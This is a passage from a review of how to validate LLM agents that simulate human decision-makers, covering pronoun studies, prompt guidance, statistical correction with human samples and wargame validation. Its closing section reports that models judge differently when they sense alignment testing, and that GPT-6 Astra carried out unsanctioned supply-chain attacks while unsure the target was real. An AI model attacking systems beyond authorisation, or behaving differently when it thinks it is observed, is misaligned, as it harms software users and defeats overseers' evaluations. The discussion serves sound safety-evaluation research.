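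Newer models behave more like people. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) simulated conversations between people of unequal status, such as a school principal and a teacher. The table gives each group of pronouns as a percentage of all words.

| Speakers | "I", "me": leader | "I", "me": subordinate | "We", "us": leader | "We", "us": subordinate |
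|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.30 | 5.60 | 2.10 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o, first persona prompt | 1.84 | 2.08 | 2.54 | 2.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.66 | 2.32 | 3.66 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5 | 0.77 | 1.15 | 3.71 | 3.15 |

Better models may be only part of the reason for the improvement. The new task or prompts probably helped too, because Llama 3.1 70B, which was used in both studies, showed the opposite of the human pattern for "I" in the earlier study and a slight human-like difference in the later one. All three GPT models used "I" much less than people did, regardless of status.

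A model that fails this test doesn't do something that people do without thinking. Passing it proves less, since a model could learn how bosses talk without status affecting its decisions. Comparing reasons tests more directly how decisions are made. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) compared people's own reasons for wanting or not wanting a product with reasons that models wrote for them. People's own reasons predicted their purchase intentions best, and the simulated ones often made predictions worse.

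### Describing fear and imposing it

Researchers can tell a simulated president in a prompt that a missile will land in six minutes, that the president has not slept for two days and that thousands of families depend on the decision. This gives the model more text to work from, but the model is not sleep-deprived and has nobody to protect. Researchers can partly recreate time pressure by limiting how much a model writes before it answers, but they have no equivalent way to recreate fear, fatigue or responsibility.

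Defenders of simulation can reply that these states show in what people say and write. People have described their fear in memoirs, interviews and emergency calls, and a model trained on such texts may have learned how frightened people decide as well as how they talk. In PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*, Vijjini argues that AI systems learn social dynamics along with words. The pronoun results give this some support, since GPT-4.1 reproduced a habit most people don't know they have.

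The traces may be faint, however. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found less disagreement in simulated conversations than in human ones. The simulated conversations also had fewer words about social life, slightly fewer about the senses and the body, and more about thinking and achievement. People also write most accounts of a crisis afterwards, when they are calm and want their decisions to make sense.

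An experiment with tired people could help decide between these views. Researchers would keep a random half of their volunteers awake overnight, then give everyone a set of new decisions. Agents would face the same decisions, with half told that they had not slept. A separate group of rested people would predict how the sleepless volunteers chose. If the agents' choices shifted as the sleepless volunteers' did, even where the rested group predicted otherwise, language would contain more information about the effects of tiredness than people's common beliefs do. If the agents' choices matched the predictions instead, the agents would only be repeating those beliefs.

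### Guiding how a model reads the situation

Some mismatches occur simply because the model misunderstands the task. When GPT-4o played shoppers in a pricing study, it often refused free products because it took the zero price for a mistake. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* proposes two additions to the prompt. Context formation describes the whole experiment, including conditions that a participant would not normally hear about. Context navigation tells the model how to reason about its decision. In the pricing study, context formation alone made purchases fall steadily as prices rose, as they do among people.

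Two harder experiments required players to work out what others knew. In one, buyers didn't know whether a product was worth $3.50 or nothing, but sometimes a few others did. When some buyers knew, people treated an empty queue as a bad sign and were less put off by a long one. In the other, inventors could promise to pay backers a bonus if too few people funded a project. With human players, good projects that offered a bonus were funded more often when the inventor chose to offer it than when it was assigned at random. The table shows GPT-4o's results. Each row has its own scale, so numbers are comparable only within a row.

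| Finding | People | Ordinary prompt | With context formation | With both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed buyers make an empty queue less attractive | −1.14 | 0.59 | −0.77 | −0.42 |
| Informed buyers make a long queue less off-putting | 0.85 | −0.97 | No estimate | 1.60 |
| Good projects do better when inventors choose the bonus | 3.10 | −4.27 | −5.06 | 2.45 |

With the ordinary prompt, all three effects were in the opposite direction from the human ones. With both additions, GPT-4o and three other models reproduced the direction of every human finding. The sizes were less accurate. GPT-4o's first queue effect was less than half the human one, and its second was nearly twice as large. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 needed only context formation to match the human directions in the queue experiment, so stronger reasoning can sometimes help a model behave like people once the task is clear.

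But the guidance contained much of the answer. For the queue, the model's instructions were to consider what "the observable cue suggests" and update its belief, which is how the original study explains people's behaviour. For the bonuses, they were to calculate with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Few investors do that in their heads, so the agents probably reached the same result as people by a different method. The researchers argue that the model can't have been recalling the published results, because the ordinary prompt failed. But a full description of the design could also help a model recognise the study, just as naming Asch's experiment changed gpt-oss-120B's answers.

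Training a model on human choices removes the need to give it an explanation for each task. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, predicted people's responses better by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks new to it. This gain is about twice the average loss from reasoning training. However, there is no comparable record of leaders' decisions in crises to train on.

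The developers of the two-part method recommend basing the guidance for an experiment that nobody has run on either the theory under test or pilot studies in which people think aloud. Guidance based on the theory would build the expected answer into the agents, so a researcher simulating a new kind of crisis would need at least a few people to play through it first.

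## When a simulated result can be carried over to people

Researchers most want simulated leaders for situations where human data are scarce, but that scarcity also makes the simulations hard to check. Researchers cannot, for example, compare a simulated president with real presidents under nuclear threat. They can compare agents with people in a public goods game, but people are also cheap to recruit for one. In many useful cases between these two, researchers can recruit some people, though fewer than they would like, and use their responses to test and correct the simulation.

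### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for such corrections in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, apply it to two large American surveys and trace its logic to older survey statistics. Each person in the human sample gets a simulated counterpart with the same background. The researchers also simulate a much larger number of people from the same population, and then calculate:

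Corrected estimate = average of all simulated answers + average of (human answer − counterpart's answer)

If the agents say yes too often, the differences in the second term are negative on average and pull the estimate down.

In an invented example, officials read about a border crisis and say whether they would order an air strike (yes = 1, no = 0). The average of 10,000 simulated answers is 0.70. The researchers also question 100 real officials, whose answers average 0.50. The simulated answers for those same 100 officials average 0.65. Adding the difference between the real and simulated averages for this group gives a corrected estimate of 0.70 + (0.50 − 0.65) = 0.55.

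The corrected estimate is higher than the human average of 0.50 because the 100 officials seem to be slightly more cautious than officials in general. Their simulated counterparts were less willing to strike than simulated officials overall (0.65 against 0.70). The correction adjusts for this difference as well as for the agents' bias.

The corrected estimate is also more precise than the human average. Suppose the differences between people and their counterparts have a standard deviation of 0.4, which here means that about 18 of the 100 officials disagree with their counterparts. The variance of yes-or-no answers that average 0.70 is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, so the variance of the corrected estimate is

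0.4²/100 + 0.21/10,000 = 0.001621

The human answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average of n answers has a variance of 0.25/n. Without the simulation, it would take 0.25/0.001621, or about 154 officials, to reach the same precision as 100 officials with it.

| Evidence | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated answers alone | 0.70 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| 100 officials alone | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
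| Both, with the correction | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.63 |

The simulated answers alone give by far the narrowest interval, but it is almost certainly in the wrong place. In a simulated school survey described in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025), six or fewer simulated answers gave an interval too wide to be useful, while about 18 or more gave one so narrow that it missed the true value.

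### When the correction gains nothing

The simulation adds more when it predicts more accurately which people will say yes. The next table changes only the standard deviation of the paired differences in the example.

| Standard deviation of the differences | What 100 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 594 |
| 0.3 | 271 |
| 0.4 | 154 |
| 0.5 | 99 |
| 0.6 | 69 |

The gain vanishes when the differences between human and simulated answers vary as much as the human answers do. This would happen if every agent gave the same answer, since subtracting a constant from the human answers doesn't change how much they vary. Many simulated populations give overly uniform answers, which limits the gain. With agents that said yes at random 70% of the time, a study of 100 people would be only as precise as a study of about 54 people without agents. Researchers can avoid this loss by giving the simulated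 answers less weight in both parts of the formula. With a weight of zero, the estimate is the human average.

Adding more simulated answers helps little. Increasing them from 10,000 to a million would make the sample of 100 officials as informative as a sample of 156, up from 154, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample.

The gains in practice have been much smaller than in the example. Wei and Zhu tested 83 survey questions on health and opinions. For estimating averages, the best language-model predictions were worth 2.6% more respondents in the health survey and 2.8% more in the opinion survey. Predictions from ordinary statistical models trained on human answers were worth roughly 7 to 12% more. The language models were small or are now old, and they were given only basic facts about each person, such as age, education and occupation. A newer model given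 a detailed profile might do better.

Simulation needs no earlier answers to learn from, which is an advantage when researchers have just invented a crisis and have no such answers to train a statistical model on. When Wei and Zhu predicted how people rated their own health, GPT-5-mini did about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people.

The method also works for experiments. Researchers correct the average for each group, with and without a deadline, and then subtract one from the other. If the gain were as large as in the invented example, the 48 teams of experts in the Taiwan Strait wargame would have been as informative as about 74 teams.

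There is no general rule for how many people are enough. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) lists considerations such as how much answers vary, how many people respond and whether the researcher wants results for subgroups. Wei and Zhu warn that very small samples make the correction unstable and the usual intervals unreliable.

They also stress that the people and the simulated population must represent the same group, which is the hardest condition to meet in studies of leaders. Researchers can use the responses of a hundred students to correct a simulation of students, but if the personas are presidents, those responses only show how simulated presidents differ from real students. Correction can therefore make a study of officers or diplomats cheaper, but it cannot extend the result to heads of state unless some heads of state take part.

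### Trusting the agents after a successful test

Many researchers skip the correction. They show that agents match people in one setting, then use agents alone in a related one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* calls this validate-then-simulate. The paper cites a proposal to use it where human evidence is difficult or impossible to obtain, for instance in ethically riskier versions of studies like the Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. If the approach were sound, it would solve the problem described at the start of this section.

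Small errors in a simulation can add up to a large error in an estimated effect. Suppose simulated leaders order air strikes five percentage points too often when there is a deadline and five points too rarely when there isn't. If half the runs have a deadline, the errors cancel in the overall average, but the estimated effect of the deadline is ten points too large. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a demonstration in which a model's labels were correct 90% of the time, but an analysis based on them was off by about 30%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

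Simulations also produce effects where human studies find none. In the project that repeated 156 psychology and management experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. Some of those may have been real effects that the human studies were too small to detect. Still, if one model had both rates, its significant results would be almost no help in predicting whether people show the effect.

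A researcher can safely substitute agents for people only if they know that the agents' errors are unrelated to whatever the study compares. A researcher who knew that much about how people behave in the new setting would have little need for the simulation. This objection seems decisive for precise estimates but is weaker for rough ones, since a simulation that has correctly predicted the direction of many similar effects provides some evidence about the next.

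### Tests on new scenarios

The strength of a simulated result as evidence about people depends on what the tests of the model covered. A review of 53 studies comparing language models with human participants found only one that had tested the models on new scenarios and compared them with human predictions of the same data. If a model remembers the test scenarios, its score is weak evidence of how it would perform on new ones.

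*This human study did not involve human subjects* describes how Manning and Horton limit this problem by defining the whole set of scenarios in advance and testing a random sample of it. In a hypothetical crisis study, researchers combine five deadlines, five balances of military strength, four kinds of opponent and four things at stake, which makes 400 scenarios. People play a random 40 of them. The researchers use 20 to find the prompt that best predicts people's choices and the other 20 to measure how wrong its predictions still are.

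If people play a random sample of 40 of the 400 scenarios, the agents' measured error on that sample applies, with a margin of uncertainty, to all 400. This holds even if the model has memorised some scenarios, because a random sample will contain them in about the same proportion as the full set. The result does not apply to scenarios outside the set or to players unlike those who took part. But it would replace a vague claim that agents are realistic with a number, and a well-funded wargaming programme could run 40 scenarios.

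Researchers can go beyond the set only if they are confident that the model's training data did not include the new scenarios or others like them. This is easiest to check when that data is public, but the models that imitate people best have usually been large commercial ones whose developers keep their training data secret.

### Several models and wordings

A result that appears with only one model or one wording is unlikely to tell us much about people. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) argues that the amount of checking should grow with the claim and with what depends on it. Applied to the question of deadlines, its advice looks like this:

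| Claim | What researchers should vary |
|---|---|
| Deadlines may make leaders escalate | Prompts, models and the random seed that settles a run's chance events |
| They do so because leaders fear losing their opportunity | Also the design, with plausible alternatives for how agents remember and communicate |
| Governments should avoid setting deadlines | A wider range of all these, with enough runs for a precise estimate |

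Payne's tournament would fail even the least demanding of these checks, because the deadline greatly changed GPT-5.2's behaviour and barely affected the other two models. Even a result that passed would be weaker evidence than it seems, because developers train their models on much the same books and websites. Agreement among five models is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to five independent pieces.

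Before interpreting the agents' choices, researchers should also check that they understand the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares models with people in a game about racing to develop AI, tests whether agents can track the state of play and whether their choices stay the same when the task is presented differently. An agent that has lost count of the turns may escalate before a deadline for reasons unrelated to time pressure.

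Fluent explanations can hide such failures. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) recommends that evaluators judge agents from a bare record of their actions, with the written reasons removed. It also offers the hypothesis that subject experts with no background in simulation are the most easily misled. This would be easy to test with a wargame. Half the evaluators would see only the moves, and the other half would also see the agents' reasons. If the second group rated the same moves as more realistic, the written reasons would be raising the ratings.

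### Predictions made before the human data arrive

Researchers can adjust a simulation until it matches a result they already know, as those who simulated shoppers and their carts did. Registering the simulated result before collecting the human data prevents this. The registration should specify the model version, the prompts, the number of runs, the predicted effect size and how large an error would count as a failure.

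A registered prediction should also include a rival forecast. If a simulation predicts that a deadline will raise the rate of air strikes by 20 points and the human experiment finds 15, the prediction is impressive only if experts or a simple rule would have done worse. In Vivalt's study of economic experiments, always predicting no effect was a strong baseline. Researchers could register both forecasts for a wargame that officers will play next month.

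### Testing agents on past crises

Researchers can compare simulated decisions with those real leaders made in historical crises, when the stakes were real. A match may be weak evidence, however, because the model's training data usually includes the outcome. For example, a simulated Kennedy who chooses a blockade in October 1962 may only be repeating published accounts of the crisis.

Removing the names doesn't solve the problem. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that a model can infer which event a prompt describes and use what it knows about it without saying so. They regard many supposed predictions as retrodictions, accounts of what has already happened. Researchers can check for this by changing a decisive fact. If the simulated Kennedy still orders a blockade when the missiles are already operational and the Soviet fleet has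 sailed home, the agent is probably following the historical record.

Crises that begin after a model's training data ends are a cleaner test, but they are few and each has only one outcome. Someone guessing at random between escalation and restraint would get three crises in a row right one time in eight. Historians often need years to establish what a government knew when it made its decision, and by then newer models will have been trained on press coverage of the crisis.

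### What different researchers would allow

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, see validation as an old problem that language models may have made worse. Social scientists have built simulated societies from simple rules since the 1970s, and critics have long complained that the rules had little basis in evidence. Replacing the rules with a language model makes the agents more lifelike, but nobody can fully explain why a model gave a particular answer. In their review, Larooij and Törnberg found that studies often validated their simulations by whether the behaviour looked plausible, or by outcomes only loosely connected with the mechanism they were supposed to test.

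*LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) cites, as part of its evidence, that simulated doctors diagnosed only about 40% of cases correctly, well below human experts. Better models can close that gap without making the simulation reliable, because a simulated doctor who never made a mistake would also be unlike a real one.

Wu and colleagues would permit simulation within stated limits. They reviewed 21 studies and found that most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half examined whether the agents varied as much as people do. They want researchers to check this variation more carefully when their research question depends on it, to report it alongside averages, and to claim only general patterns of group behaviour when the agents are too alike.

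This rule is sensible, but it is harder to apply to leaders than to crowds. Simulated group patterns can often be right despite errors about individuals, because many individuals contribute to them. A nuclear crisis may depend on two people, so a simulation that captures only what leaders typically do could miss how a government's particular opponent would act, which is what the government needs to know.

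A third position is that researchers should use simulations before human studies. According to *Humans Are More Diverse*, position papers on the subject find pilot and exploratory uses the most defensible, unless researchers have validated the simulation on the relevant population. A pilot run can reveal that a briefing is confusing or that one option is so attractive that nobody will choose another. If the simulation is wrong, the researchers lose some time, and the human study that follows corrects the mistake.

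*Theorizing with Large Language Models* (Tranchero, Brenninkmeijer and colleagues, 2024) shows how LLM agents can help generate hypotheses. The researchers started from an experiment in which groups of people searched for the most valuable of several projects. When the organisers revealed where a moderately valuable project was, people earned less and found the best one less often, apparently because they stopped exploring. GPT-4 agents also earned less in that condition. The researchers then changed the experiment in ways nobody had tried with people. In larger groups, agents favoured the moderate project more strongly, and their stated reasons suggested conformity. When agents had to share the reward with others who chose the same project, they stopped crowding around the moderate one.

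Both results are worth testing on people, and Tranchero and colleagues state that the results cannot refute a theory until someone does so. They also ask agents to explain their choices and consider this an important advantage. The explanations are a useful source of ideas, but conformity as an explanation needs to be tested on people, just as the behaviour does.

If researchers use simulations to decide which human studies to run, they may never test a correct idea that failed in simulation. Supporters of the exploratory position rarely discuss this risk. For example, if a simulated leader never makes concessions, a researcher may drop a planned study of what makes leaders concede. Running a few human studies on ideas that failed in simulation would show how often such ideas hold for people.

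Errors matter more in wargames because officials may act on what they learn. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames*, note that experts use serious wargames to explore the implications of strategic decisions. In 2026, Matlin and Riedl called for an auditable safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, backed by evidence that outsiders can check. This would shift the burden of proof from critics, who now have to show that a simulation misleads officials, to its users, who would have to show in advance that it is good enough for the decision it is meant to inform.

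These positions mostly concern different uses, so they conflict less than they appear to. A simulation used to improve a questionnaire needs hardly any validation. A researcher who wants to publish an estimate for a group of people needs data from some of those people to correct it. A government that wants to base a crisis plan on simulated leaders needs even stronger validation, and nobody yet knows how to provide it for decisions that no comparable person has faced.

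### When the agent is the object of study

Researchers who study a model for its own sake still have to carry results from one setting to another. For example, a defence ministry wants to know whether a model that gave cautious advice in an exercise will also do so when the advice could start a war. The model receives everything as text, so real stakes can affect it only if something in the text indicates that they are real.

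Such signals can affect a model's answers. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that models' judgements about war change when they are tested for alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. A safety test that models recognise may therefore misrepresent how they would behave in use. In the game that Rivera and colleagues ran in 2024, telling agents that the crisis was only a simulation had no significant effect, but an agent can believe that nothing is at stake without believing that somebody is judging its answer.

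Models can also work out for themselves that a situation is artificial. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would carry out unauthorised attacks on software that others rely on. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that the model often correctly pointed out flaws in the simulated environment, and that it often described the same target as both real and simulated at different points in a single run. It frequently attacked while expressing substantial uncertainty. The institute accepts that awareness of the simulation may have contributed to some of the attacks, but still considers the behaviour concerning. That seems right, because a model that attacks a target that may well be real risks harming someone.

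A ministry can't assume that a model that behaves well in a test will also behave well in real use. Testers could run the same scenario with and without a statement that the target is real, but the model may not believe the statement.

The best check is to compare the simulation with what the model later does in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) reports that simulating a model's ordinary use before release helps forecast how often it will misbehave afterwards. Researchers without access to a company's private records can start such simulations from public collections of conversations.

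No comparable record exists for advice in a nuclear crisis, but a ministry could begin with routine incidents. It could give the model each day's reports, labeling a random half as an exercise and the rest as live, and compare the advice under the two labels before officials acted on any of it.
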